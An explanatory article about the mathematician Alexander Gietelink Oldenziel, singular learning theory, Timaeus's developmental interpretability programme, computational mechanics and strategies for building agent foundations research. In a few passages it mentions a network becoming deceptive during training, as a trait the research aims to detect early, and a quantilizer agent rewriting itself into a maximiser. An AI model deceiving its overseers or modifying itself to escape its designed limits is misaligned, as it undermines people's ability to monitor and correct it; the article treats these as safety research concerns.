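# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel on singular learning theory, agent foundations and AI progress

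## Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's career and the theory he draws on

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is a Dutch mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people. He co-founded Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics, to neural networks. He also helps run ILIAD, a series of conferences on theoretical alignment, and the training programmes that grew from it. Researchers in theoretical alignment look for principled reasons to expect a system that behaves well in testing to keep behaving well outside it. Gietelink Oldenziel has been one of the field's active organisers since 2023, and because the field is small, its organisers have a good deal of influence over which ideas newcomers meet.

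### Public career

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel trained in mathematics and was a doctoral student at University College London in October 2023. Most of his writing appears on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. On his profile, he directs readers to two shortforms, which are running threads of brief posts by one author. Many of his opinions therefore exist only as a few paragraphs with replies underneath. He also endorses Crocker's rules on his profile, meaning that he invites others to be blunt and takes responsibility for not being offended.

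The first large event in his public career in alignment was a summit on SLT in the summer of 2023, meant to introduce singular learning theorists and alignment researchers, who had little contact with each other. His profile lists the announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, under 1 April of that year. The advertised speakers included him, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the statistician Susan Wei. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) gives the summit's dates as 19 June to 1 July. The first week consisted of tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute, and the second of research talks at an inn in Berkeley.

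Planning for Timaeus began the same month. Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) announced the organisation on 22 October in *Announcing Timaeus*, with a grant of $142,000 and a research agenda that came from Murfet. Jesse Hoogland was executive director, Stan van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel was responsible for "Strategy & Outreach". Outreach was a substantial part of the plan because the founders thought that AI safety was short of senior researchers and that SLT could bring in established mathematicians, physicists and biologists. By the end of 2023 the calendar included a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and a conference in Oxford. The founders conceded that progress in the theory, and the outreach itself, might also speed up AI capabilities, and said they were taking advice on how to handle that.

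It is unclear whether Gietelink Oldenziel still holds a post at Timaeus in late 2026. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had joined forces in a new nonprofit, Sequent, which was soon renamed Resolution. Its founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, but not Gietelink Oldenziel, and his own profile lists no employer. In a 2026 post, he compares the agendas of Timaeus and Simplex, another theory group, and says the mathematics of each came from "a bearded ur-figure", referring to Sumio Watanabe, the founder of SLT, and the physicist James Crutchfield. He writes about both groups in the third person, but neither this nor his absence from Resolution's founding team proves that he has left Timaeus.

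His current work for ILIAD is easier to confirm. The announcements of its first conference, in June 2024, and its second, in April 2025, appear on his profile, and a 2026 post under his name introducing new fellowships uses the phrase "our current applicant count". Iliad, the body behind them, describes itself as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. It has worked with PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), which brings researchers from fields such as biology, physics and the social sciences into AI safety. Iliad describes its fellowship and its month-long course as successors to a pilot residency that the two organisations ran together. That residency connects him to PIBBSS through Iliad, but it does not show that he held a position at PIBBSS.

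The Iliad course includes agent foundations, which he has written about since 2023. Agent foundations is conceptual and mathematical work on what agency, goals and intelligent behaviour are, with the aim of helping alignment. Its researchers ask, for example, what it means for a system to have a goal, whereas SLT researchers start from an actual learning machine and study which solutions it will settle on.

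### Many parameter settings, one function

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine which function it computes. Different parameter values can give the same function, whereas classical statistics mostly assumes that they give different ones. For example, the network f(x) = b·tanh(ax) has a single hidden unit and two parameters, a and b. If either parameter is zero, the output is zero whatever the other is. Flipping the signs of both parameters also leaves the function unchanged, as does swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, in a larger network.

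If the correct function is zero, the settings that fit perfectly form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. This crossing is a singularity, a point where the set of best parameters stops being a smooth curve. The usual statistical approximations fail near it, but Watanabe's theory provides replacements that hold there too.

The central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures a model's effective complexity near a solution. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). One way to define it is by the volume of parameter space where the loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best value. As ε shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many parameter settings near the solution do almost equally well.

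Two losses with the same number of parameters show the difference. The loss a² + b² is lowest only at the origin, and the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of area πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1. The loss a²b² is, up to a constant, the squared error of the tanh network near its crossing. Its settings with loss below ε form a cross-shaped region along both axes. Within the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, this region has area 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), with natural logarithms here and below. The exponent of ε is 1/2, so λ = 1/2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22, which is about 700 times as much.

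The slowly growing logarithm in the second area comes from the crossing. SLT describes it with a separate number, the multiplicity, which matters less than λ.

Lin describes a general method for finding the exponent λ when nobody can read it off a picture, as with an arbitrary network. The method is to find a change of parameters that resolves the singularities, so that the loss becomes a product of even powers times a factor that never reaches zero. If a coordinate u enters the loss as u²ᵏ, and the change of variables multiplies areas by uʰ, that coordinate gives the ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest such ratio is λ. The loss a²b² is already in this form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for each coordinate, so λ = 1/2. For a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies the area element by |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Both values agree with the areas.

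In a regular model, one without such degeneracy, λ is half the number of parameters. In a singular model it can be far lower, which is why the parameter count is a poor measure of a trained network's complexity. Watanabe also showed that when a model can represent the true distribution, the average excess error of Bayesian prediction on new data falls as λ/n, where n is the number of training samples.

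### Free energy and phase transitions

SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings rather than picking one. After n samples, the weight on each setting is its prior weight times e^(−nL), where L is the average loss per sample at that setting. This distribution is the posterior. Adding up the weights near a given solution shows how much of the posterior lies there. The free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of that total, so low free energy means high probability. The term comes from physics, and *Singularities against the Singularity* also compares the loss of a network with the energy landscape of a solid, whose geometry determines how the material behaves.

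For large n the leading terms are

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The term nL penalizes poor fit, where L is now the loss at the solution, and it grows in proportion to the amount of data. The term λ log n penalizes complexity and follows from the volume argument. Settings whose loss exceeds the local minimum by much more than 1/n receive almost no weight, so the sum is roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of settings within 1/n of the minimum. That volume is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. For a regular model with d parameters, the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to compare models.

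The penalties for loss and complexity grow at different rates as the number of samples, n, increases, which can lead to a phase transition. Suppose a network has two candidate solutions. A is simple and slightly inaccurate. B has a loss 0.01 lower per sample, but its λ is higher by 10, the equivalent of twenty extra parameters in a regular model. B's advantage in fit is therefore 0.01n, and its extra complexity penalty is 10 log n. The two are equal when n is about 9,100.

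| Samples (n) | B's advantage in fit (0.01n) | B's complexity penalty (10 log n) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | A, by e^59 to 1 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 85.2 | A, by e^35 to 1 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 91.0 | A, by about 3 to 1 |
| 9,500 | 95 | 91.6 | B, by about 30 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | B, by about 2,700 to 1 |

B is the more accurate solution throughout, but almost all of the posterior probability is on A for the first nine thousand samples. It then shifts to B within a few hundred samples. Near the balance point, every 112 or so additional samples multiply the odds in favour of B by e (about 2.7), so the change is abrupt relative to the whole run even though both free energies vary smoothly. The exact location of the transition is less reliable than its shape, because the formula drops smaller terms, including any difference in prior weight between the two neighbourhoods.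 A leftover difference of 5 in free energy would move the transition by more than 500 samples.

This matters for alignment because two solutions, A and B, can score almost the same on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere. For example, A might be a shortcut and B the computation the designers wanted. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and so only indirectly shape the network's internal structure and how it generalises. *SLT for AI Safety* (2025) goes further and finds that the methods that align models are essentially the same as those that make them more capable, differing mainly in the choice of data. If that is right, a theory of which solution a given body of data selects would also explain what alignment training does. It would not determine which solution people ought to want. Resolution, whose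 founders include Timaeus's own leaders, acknowledges this limit, saying that SLT might provide ways to control what models learn but not determine how to use them.

A more technical difficulty is that engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), not Bayesian updating. SGD adjusts a single parameter setting step by step to reduce the loss, while the n in the table counts samples, not training steps. A commenter raised this under the founding post of Timaeus, asking whether anyone had established phase transitions in networks larger than toy models. The commenter pointed out that many training runs show an S-shaped drop in loss, which can have causes other than a phase transition, such as several components learning together.

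The reply separated two phenomena. In a Bayesian phase transition the posterior jumps from one region to another at a critical number of samples, as in the example above. In a dynamical phase transition the path of SGD lingers under the influence of one critical point of the loss, a place where the slope vanishes, and then passes to the influence of another, often with a visible plateau at each. The link between them is not obvious, the reply granted, but SLT offers a test. When SGD passes from one solution to a better-fitting one, a Bayesian transition can stand behind the move if the later solution has the higher learning coefficient. (With a lower loss and a lower λ as well, the later solution would have the lower free energy at every sample size, and there would be no crossing.)

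Researchers can estimate λ near each solution and compare the estimates. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues had done this by then in the toy model of superposition, a very small network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions. According to the reply, the existence of Bayesian transitions in larger systems was "not established yet", though one could be reasonably confident that they exist. Work on larger systems was under way.

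## The 2023 proposal to interpret neural networks through their training

In July 2023, just after the first SLT summit, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden (2023) proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* to understand neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. They built this programme on the idea that abrupt changes in training are Bayesian phase transitions, which nobody had yet shown. The four signed the text jointly, without indicating which ideas came from Gietelink Oldenziel.

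Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually try to reverse-engineer a trained network into features, the concepts it represents, and circuits, the groups of connections that compute with them. Hoogland and his co-authors wanted to study how the network forms during training, one phase transition at a time, much as an embryologist studies a developing organism. Naomi Saphra had already urged researchers to examine checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at different points in training. Hoogland said in the comments that his group's proposal differed from hers mainly in its emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them.

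### The case for phase transitions

The authors gave three reasons for this emphasis. One was that such transitions exist. Their leading example was the induction head, part of a small circuit that continues repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" occurs early in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. Earlier researchers had seen this circuit form abruptly and had reported sudden changes in chess programs and other networks.

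They also expected transitions to be easy to find, because some measurable quantities diverge and large-scale order appears near a second-order (or continuous) phase transition. SLT supplies two quantities to monitor: the learning coefficient λ and the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the fit varies across the posterior. They admitted that they did not know how to construct finer ones.

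Their remaining reason was universality. Every mouse is unique, but the organs of all mice fit together in the same way, and biology would be impossible otherwise. If networks trained on similar data also develop similar parts, what researchers learn from one applies to the others. The proposal linked this hope to the universality classes of physics, in which very different materials behave identically near a continuous transition. That link is weaker than the comparison with biology. The switch between solutions A and B in the free energy example above is a first-order transition, a jump between two separate states. Such a jump may be easy to spot, but the theory of universality classes does not cover it.

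The proposal's central conjecture was that most of what deep-learning researchers call phase transitions during training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT. The authors acknowledged the objection that a run of SGD is like the path of a single particle, and physicists do not speak of phase transitions in a single particle. They replied that the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both the path of SGD and the Bayesian posterior, and they had checked the details by hand in the toy model of superposition. However, a common cause is not enough to establish the conjecture, because two effects of the same geometry can occur at different times, or one can occur without the other.

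The proposal's modest goal for alignment was to detect when a network's structure changes and trace the change to a subset of the weights, so that evaluators would know when and where to look. Its larger goal was to stop a training run, or intervene in it, as deceptiveness or another dangerous trait began to form. A more speculative aim came from logic. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a program in a certain simple language is the same thing as a record of its own construction from axioms by rules of deduction. The hope was to read the history of a network's transitions as a similar record, with each transition corresponding to a deduction.

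John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that they had understated their case. He argued that a network changes slowly within a phase, so observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to react. Extrapolation fails at a transition, so he thought transitions mattered most for safety. His argument holds even if only a few structures form in transitions, as long as those are the dangerous ones.

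The proposal requires a timely warning that a structure is forming. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether anyone could identify an algorithm inside a network before the network suddenly started to use it. Murfet answered that performance on training and test data lags behind a transition, and that in the team's limited experience λ moved earlier. He did not know whether λ moved early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

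The 2023 proposal listed four "Axes of Failure" for the programme. Transitions might be too infrequent, so that a few large structures such as induction heads form abruptly while the network acquires almost everything else gradually. They might be too frequent to sort through. They might be too large, each involving most of the network, so that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole thing every time. Or they might be too isolated, leaving a list of separate structures that nobody could combine into an account of the finished model. The proposal offered evidence mainly against transitions being too large: networks can learn well even when training confines them to a very low-dimensional set of changes, and engineers can often prune many connections without much harm.

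### Generalisation and the path of training

Large neural networks often do well on new data, even though they are flexible enough to fit anything. A classical worry in statistics is that such a model will overfit, meaning that it will fit the noise in its training data and do badly on new data. In a comment on another researcher's post, Gietelink Oldenziel called classical learning theory flawed because it predicts that networks should overfit when they do not. He wrote that the correct way to understand the matter is through SLT. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan (2024), Murfet attributed the difference to a property of the class of models, the one that "singular" refers to in the theory's name.

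The argument for this claim is about inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose two solutions have the same loss after 10,000 samples, one with λ = 5 and the other with λ = 10. By the free energy formula, the posterior favours the first, simpler solution by a factor of about 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰. Nobody has to add this preference for simplicity, and it lets a network with very many parameters behave like a small model.

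The explanation holds for an ideal Bayesian learner. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who later reviewed the proposal, counted developmental interpretability among the most interesting agendas in the field. But she thought it should centre on generalisation, whether or not phase transitions were involved, because alignment methods have to generalise correctly from the data available. A good enough theory might also help specify how to infer human values from human behaviour, since people learn too.

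Kosoy named two things SLT still lacks. The first is an extension to SGD or some other practical algorithm, because exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation. She suggested looking at random sampling methods that approach the Bayesian answer over time, and wondered whether some geometric quantity governs how long they take, as λ governs how many samples a learner needs. The second is an explanation of what makes real architectures special. Many models are singular, including the two-parameter tanh network described earlier, but most of them are useless for language. SLT does not yet explain why transformers, the architecture behind current language models, learn so well. Kosoy wrote that SLT would become the theory of deep learning if it had both pieces. Gietelink Oldenziel's comment makes nearly the same claim without those conditions.

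*a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* (2024), a post whose author thanks Gietelink Oldenziel among others for discussions, describes a further difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. The author imagines a loss landscape with two craters whose floors look the same, one isolated and the other with a valley running down into it. SGD will reach the second far more often because it can improve the loss by fixing one parameter at a time, whereas reaching the isolated crater requires getting several things right at once. If the floors are identical, so are their learning coefficients, and λ measured at the end of training cannot explain why the network ended up where it did.

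Simon Pepin Lehalleur replied on behalf of developmental interpretability. He agreed that the argument rules out a naive equation of SGD with Bayesian learning, but doubted that anyone had held that view except about toy models. He claimed that the geometry of the landscape controls how circuits develop, step by step, and that researchers can find out which geometric quantities matter. He considered λ the most important of these, but not the only one. This position is easier to defend than the 2023 conjecture, because local geometry could control how structures develop without a single Bayesian phase transition.

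### Stages in small language models

In 2024, Hoogland, Murfet and four colleagues, who did not include Gietelink Oldenziel, took the programme beyond the toy model. They trained two kinds of small transformer. Some were language models with two layers and about 3 million parameters, and others were 50,000-parameter networks that had to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. In both settings, earlier researchers had seen the emergence of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the input without any change to the parameters.

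At each checkpoint, the team estimated the local learning coefficient, the value of λ around the network's current parameters. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve of λ over training became flat. Separately, they recorded each checkpoint's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, compressed these to a few dimensions that kept about 70% of the variation, and looked for turning points in the resulting path. Neither method requires a guess about what the network is learning.

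Training of the language model fell into five stages:

| Stage | What happened in the language model | Supporting measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It learned bigrams, or which token tends to follow which | Its predictions came within about 0.3 nats of the bigram frequencies in the data |
| 2 | It learned longer sequences and began to use position | Its loss on common three- and four-token sequences changed sharply relative to its average loss |
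| 3 | It began the induction circuit | Heads 2 and 5 in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token |
| 4 | It completed the induction circuit | Heads 7 and 8 in the second layer began to find earlier matches, and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | It converged | |

(A token is a word or part of a word, a head is a component that moves information between positions in the text, and a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.4 bits.)

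The number of stages proves little on its own, because this rule gives boundaries for any curve with a few bends. The better evidence for the programme is that the boundaries lined up with measurements of behaviour and structure that did not use λ. Many of the stages also did not show up in the loss. This complicates Wentworth's argument, which assumes that outside observers can see what is happening between transitions, but it strengthens the case for making internal measurements.

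It is much less clear whether these stages are phase transitions. The theory defines λ at a critical point of the loss, where the slope is zero, but in the language models the slope never came close to zero. The team acknowledged this "sleight of hand" and offered the working hypothesis that the network sits at a critical point for some part of the data. A Bayesian transition to a better-fitting solution also requires λ to rise, but λ fell in stage 3 of the language model, which the researchers could not explain, and in two late stages of the regression networks, as some of their parts collapsed into simpler forms. At least some of the stages therefore need to be explained by the path SGD takes.

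Of the four possible failures, the experiment gives the best evidence against transitions being too large, since the induction circuit showed up in a few identifiable heads. Five stages are also a manageable number, although both probes measure the network as a whole and could miss constant small transitions in part of the weights. The experiment gives almost no evidence on whether transitions are too infrequent, because the authors had described that failure as a world in which induction heads form abruptly and almost nothing else does, and the experiment found induction heads. One half of a circuit forms in stage 3 and the other in stage 4, which is weak evidence against transitions being isolated.

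### What the learning coefficient measures

Even a well-behaved estimate of λ may have little to do with Watanabe's theorems. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a post by a researcher who has also studied λ in small networks, compares SLT to the harmonic oscillator in physics, an idealised spring that approximates many systems in some limit but describes few exactly. Watanabe's formula becomes exact as the number of samples grows while the network stays fixed. Real networks have so many parameters that the number of samples needed to guarantee the formula could be exponentially large. The formula also requires an exact singularity, which a slight imperfection destroys.

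For example, if the loss is a⁴, the values of a with loss below ε form an interval of width 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Adding a small term, 0.01a², changes λ to 1/2, the value for an ordinary one-parameter model, because this term is larger than a⁴ close to zero. But the exponent at which the interval shrinks is 0.26 when ε is 1/100 and 0.36 at 1/10,000, and it reaches 0.50 only at about one in a million. A posterior based on n samples is sensitive to differences in loss of about 1/n, so a learner with a hundred samples would behave as though λ were 1/4. A value measured at that scale would describe the learner well but would be a poor estimate of the λ in the theorem.

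The post gives two stronger examples of its own. In the first, a network learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A method that treats the neurons as random draws from one common distribution predicts the network's free energy, and experiments match the prediction. The leading term is an integral over that distribution and need not be a rational number, whereas SLT always gives a rational λ. In the second, a learner approximates a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. Applying SLT requires treating the weak directions of the target matrix as exactly zero and the rest as strong. In trained networks, the strength of the i-th direction falls off roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the thousandth direction still has about 6% of the strength of the first, and no gap separates weak directions from strong ones. According to the post, SLT then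 incorrectly predicts even how fast the free energy grows.

The post's author still warmly praises Timaeus's experiments. The experiments measure thermodynamic quantities that make sense whether or not a singularity lies behind them, and the author would like people to describe the results in thermodynamic terms. This seems right. The 2023 proposal tied the measurements to the conjecture about phase transitions, but the measurements can be useful for interpretability even if the conjecture is false.

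Timaeus's later work fits this reading, because much of it concerns susceptibilities. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a system responds to a small push. Here the push is a slight change in the data, and the system is one component of the network, such as an attention head. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), researchers at Timaeus gave each token in its context a list of susceptibilities, one per component, and plotted the lists on a two-dimensional map that places similar lists close together. Following the map through training, they saw the induction circuit form and found a structure that earlier analyses had missed.

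Tokens that complete a repeated pair have a distinctive pattern of susceptibilities, and this pattern identified the heads of the induction circuit in four 3-million-parameter models. That is some support for universality, although the models differed only in their random starting points. The evidence on the size of transitions is now mixed. The main axis of structure in these models separates the expression of patterns from their suppression, and it is spread uniformly across the whole network rather than concentrated in a few heads.

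Two more papers on susceptibilities appeared at leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, and in November *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applied the theory to networks some 300 times larger than those in these experiments. Other theorists had noticed the programme by then. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) places it among several attempts at a mechanics of learning and describes it as sharing their goal but using different tools.

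### Computational mechanics and the comparison with Simplex

Gietelink Oldenziel has also promoted computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of James Crutchfield's work in physics. Its practitioners look for the smallest model that predicts a random process as well as possible. In a comment about a planned series of posts, Gietelink Oldenziel said he hoped the series would be something of "an ode to information theory" as a tool for interpretability. His collaborator Adam had wanted many academic caveats, but Gietelink Oldenziel had insisted on something short for a general audience. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Filan (2024) interviewed Shai and Riechers, the co-founders of Simplex, about applying the theory to neural networks.

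Their best-known result concerns belief states. In a simple example, a hidden machine has three states, each with its own letter, A, B or C. At each step the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then prints its state's letter with probability 0.85 or either of the other letters with probability 0.075 each. An observer who sees only the letters can never be sure of the state, but can keep a probability for each state and update all three by Bayes' rule after each letter. Those three probabilities are the observer's belief state.

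| Letters seen | Belief in state 1 | Belief in state 2 | Belief in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The three probabilities add up to one, so every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each new letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The three possible letters give three copies, each containing three more, and the points an observer can reach after many letters form a fractal.

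Simplex (2025) reports a test on a three-state process of this type, called Mess3. The researchers trained transformers only on the strings of letters, which did not show the states, the probabilities or the triangle. The theory predicted the fractal in advance, and the researchers found it in the networks' residual stream, the running record that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Few results in interpretability begin with so specific a prediction. Mess3 is an easy case in one respect. With three states and three letters, as in the example above, the probabilities of the next letter already determine the belief state, so a network that predicts well must carry the information in some form, and the surprising part is that it has the predicted geometry. A harder test is a process in which different beliefs give the same odds for the next letter but different odds for later ones.

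On 1 October 2026, Gietelink Oldenziel published a short post called *Simplex vs Timaeus: Round One*. Researchers at Simplex start with the process that generates the data, work out what an ideal predictor must track, and look for that structure in a trained network, while researchers at Timaeus start with the loss landscape and study which solutions training will reach and in what order. Simplex's approach gives sharper predictions when the generating process is known. Nobody has written down that process for English text, whereas researchers can estimate a learning coefficient or a susceptibility for a network trained on any data.

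## His strategy for agent foundations and the programmes that came of it

Timaeus and Simplex each took a theory from outside AI safety and applied it with the help of a few people who already knew it well. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks much of science advances this way and that funders of alignment research should plan for it. He argued this in November 2023 in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a written dialogue with the alignment researchers Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott. The three took the value of agent foundations for granted and discussed how to strengthen the field. They wanted it to cover more than the decision theory and logic associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the early work took place.

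Gietelink Oldenziel has also complained in forum comments that the field wastes talent. He was puzzled that so little happened outside MIRI when donors supposedly had almost limitless money, and he knew several interested people who found it hard to contribute.

### Small groups and many bets

His argument in the dialogue began with a blog post by Schubert about "pockets of predictability". For most of history people could not predict much of the world, and they may have concluded that studying it systematically was not worthwhile. But a few things, such as the motion of the planets, were simple enough to understand with the tools of the time, and science spread from there. Gietelink Oldenziel saw a similar scepticism in alignment, both among optimists at the AI labs and among pessimists who expect disaster.

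He proposed that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over a long time. Outsiders find these groups hard to judge. A group that has solved three parts of a problem but is stuck on the fourth has no answer or technology to show for its work. There are also many "False Prophets", some of them frauds and others on the wrong track. He conservatively estimated that 90–95% of academic science is predictably irrelevant, statistically manipulated or otherwise bad. But groups vary enormously, and some of the rest do valuable work. He concluded that alignment needs to "think like a VC" (venture capitalist) and place many highly specific bets.

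He gave no data for the 90–95%, and the word "predictably" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If someone can predict that a project is irrelevant, some people can judge research in advance, though who they are remains an open question.

In a shortform, he went further and claimed that novel research is inherently illegible, because if outsiders could see its value, someone would already have done it. He thought that managing science centrally pushes it towards simple, short-term projects that the least informed party can follow, and that giving money to smart people or awarding grants by lottery would probably work better.

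One commenter wanted data, and suggested checking whether the work of Nobel laureates had looked promising beforehand. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he did not think ignored outsiders drive science. He said that most progress comes through conventional academic routes, but that choosing between research directions takes inside knowledge. The commenter then distinguished what laypeople can judge from what other experts can judge. The commenter argued that experts usually understand why a colleague's approach might work, and that the colleague has less than one bit (the answer to a single yes-or-no question) of extra information about whether it will. Gietelink Oldenziel welcomed the distinction but thought that the most successful researchers are many bits ahead of their competitors. He proposed testing this by checking whether they can explain in detail why other approaches will fail.

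How much a funder can learn from expert advice matters a lot when good groups are rare. If his estimate holds for the groups that apply for grants, only 5% or 10% of them are productive. One bit of evidence in a group's favour doubles the odds that it is productive.

| Evidence in the group's favour | Chance it is productive, if 5% are | Chance it is productive, if 10% are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
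| 1 bit | 10% | 18% |
| 3 bits | 30% | 47% |
| 5 bits | 63% | 78% |

A funder who backs twenty groups at random from the pool where 5% are productive has about a 64% chance of including at least one productive group. If the funder has three bits of evidence in favour of each group, about six of the twenty can be expected to be productive. Funding many groups helps, but much less than good advice about which ones to fund.

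Gietelink Oldenziel's test might supply some of that evidence, although a fluent fraud can also criticise rivals. Criticism is more useful when it implies something others can check, such as a result that a rival's method will fail to produce. Partial results are useful for the same reason, since other experts can verify the three solved parts of a problem without knowing whether the fourth can be solved. The comparison with venture capital is weaker on feedback, because an investor eventually learns which companies made money, but a funder of alignment theory may not learn which theories were right until people already depend on them.

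### Whom to recruit, and how

Gietelink Oldenziel named three things he looks for in a researcher. The person should be "alignmentpilled", meaning they care about alignment itself and will not drift into making AI more capable or relabel an old pet topic as alignment. They should believe that experiments alone cannot guarantee safety and that theory is needed too. And they should have "swallowed the bitter lesson", the finding that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight. He complained that researchers who refuse to take large language models seriously are especially common in departments of AI and machine learning. A commenter was not surprised, because many of these researchers had spent their careers on language problems that a short prompt to GPT-4 now solved better.

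He thought that ideas, rather than money, win academics over. An academic has to believe that a problem is tractable, interesting and open to the methods they have spent years learning. His comparison was Euclid's *Elements*, which has almost no direct application but showed thinkers from Descartes to Kant what theoretical progress could look like. He thought a course in agent foundations, an idea he credited to MacDermott, could likewise show academics that the subject has intellectual substance.

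MacDermott's other proposal, "Reverse MATS", came out of a conversation with Gietelink Oldenziel the day before. MATS is a programme in which senior alignment researchers mentor junior ones, and the reverse version would have junior people help senior academics into the field. A junior researcher who had read widely about alignment would assist an expert in a subject such as information theory, and together they would look for a connection between that subject and alignment. The assistant could also catch elementary mistakes, such as assuming that a trained model's goal must match the signal used to train it. Ammann agreed that the field needed senior people but did not want to rely mainly on junior mentors. She expected to find the right academics through workshops, conferences and personal networks.

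She also said it is hard to build the field without taking sides on its content. Some scholars become absorbed in the puzzles of agency and never connect them with AI risk, so organisers have to signal clearly which questions matter. MacDermott agreed, and wondered whether newcomers should start with the basic problems of alignment and work on agency only if it suited their expertise.

Two commenters disagreed with this emphasis. One argued that nobody yet knows the right concepts for agency, and that concentrating on a few alignment problems would make everyone think alike. This commenter noted that Shannon, Darwin and Faraday laid the groundwork for their theories through open-ended exploration. The other argued that researchers in agent foundations should study how goals work and how stable they are, just as climate scientists work from day to day on understanding the climate, even if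 they want to prevent harm.

A portfolio can contain both kinds of work, but its manager still has to decide what counts as success. Gietelink Oldenziel's three criteria avoid part of this problem by screening people instead of topics, since someone who cares about alignment can be trusted to work on topics further from it. The criteria do not help a funder choose between two sincere researchers with incompatible theories.

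### Theories he has backed or questioned

He has commented on several of these theories. Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel to extend Bayesian decision theory to harder cases, including environments that none of the agent's hypotheses describes correctly. It draws on imprecise probability, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and a ticket pays $10 on heads, a Bayesian who settles on 0.5 values the ticket at $5, whether buying or selling. An agent who plans for the worst case in the set would pay at most $3 for the ticket and want at least $7 to sell one.

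Gietelink Oldenziel calls this effect "concept splintering", in which two definitions that agree for ordinary probabilities differ in the more general theory. He applied the idea to the distinction between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to ignorance. In the comment where he called classical learning theory flawed, he also defended quantilizers, agents that choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best one. The worry is that such an agent would choose to rewrite itself as a maximiser. He replied that a quantilizer can be stable, but he cited work by Appel that was not yet public, so readers could not check it.

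John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favours them. Temperature is a standard example. In a box of gas at equilibrium, thermometers at the two ends give the same reading, and once an observer knows the temperature, the molecules at one end provide no more information about those at the other. Suppose a second observer uses a different summary that also makes the two ends independent. Given that summary, the two readings are independent, but they are also always equal, which is possible only if neither can vary. So the second observer's summary must already determine the temperature.

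Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and David Lorell worked out rules for reasoning with Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. Gietelink Oldenziel said he had heard that a Bayes net was "just" a functor, a map in category theory that here would turn the arrows into conditional probabilities. Kosoy thought this seemed right, but asked whether anyone could derive the Wentworth–Lorell rules using category theory. Without such a derivation, the functor description restates what a Bayes net is but doesn't help with Wentworth's problem.

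He was more sceptical in an exchange about finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's alternative to Judea Pearl's standard theory of causality. He took David Reber to be claiming that academic work already covered finite factored sets, but saw only Pearl's usual theory in the paper Reber had linked. When he asked for a specific page, Reber replied that the two approaches differed but both addressed the question of how to study causality before anyone has chosen the variables. Reber said that hundreds of academics were working on this question and that people who did not know their results were unlikely to improve on them. Gietelink Oldenziel made the same complaint in the 2023 dialogue, saying that young people in alignment waste much of their energy reinventing the wheel.

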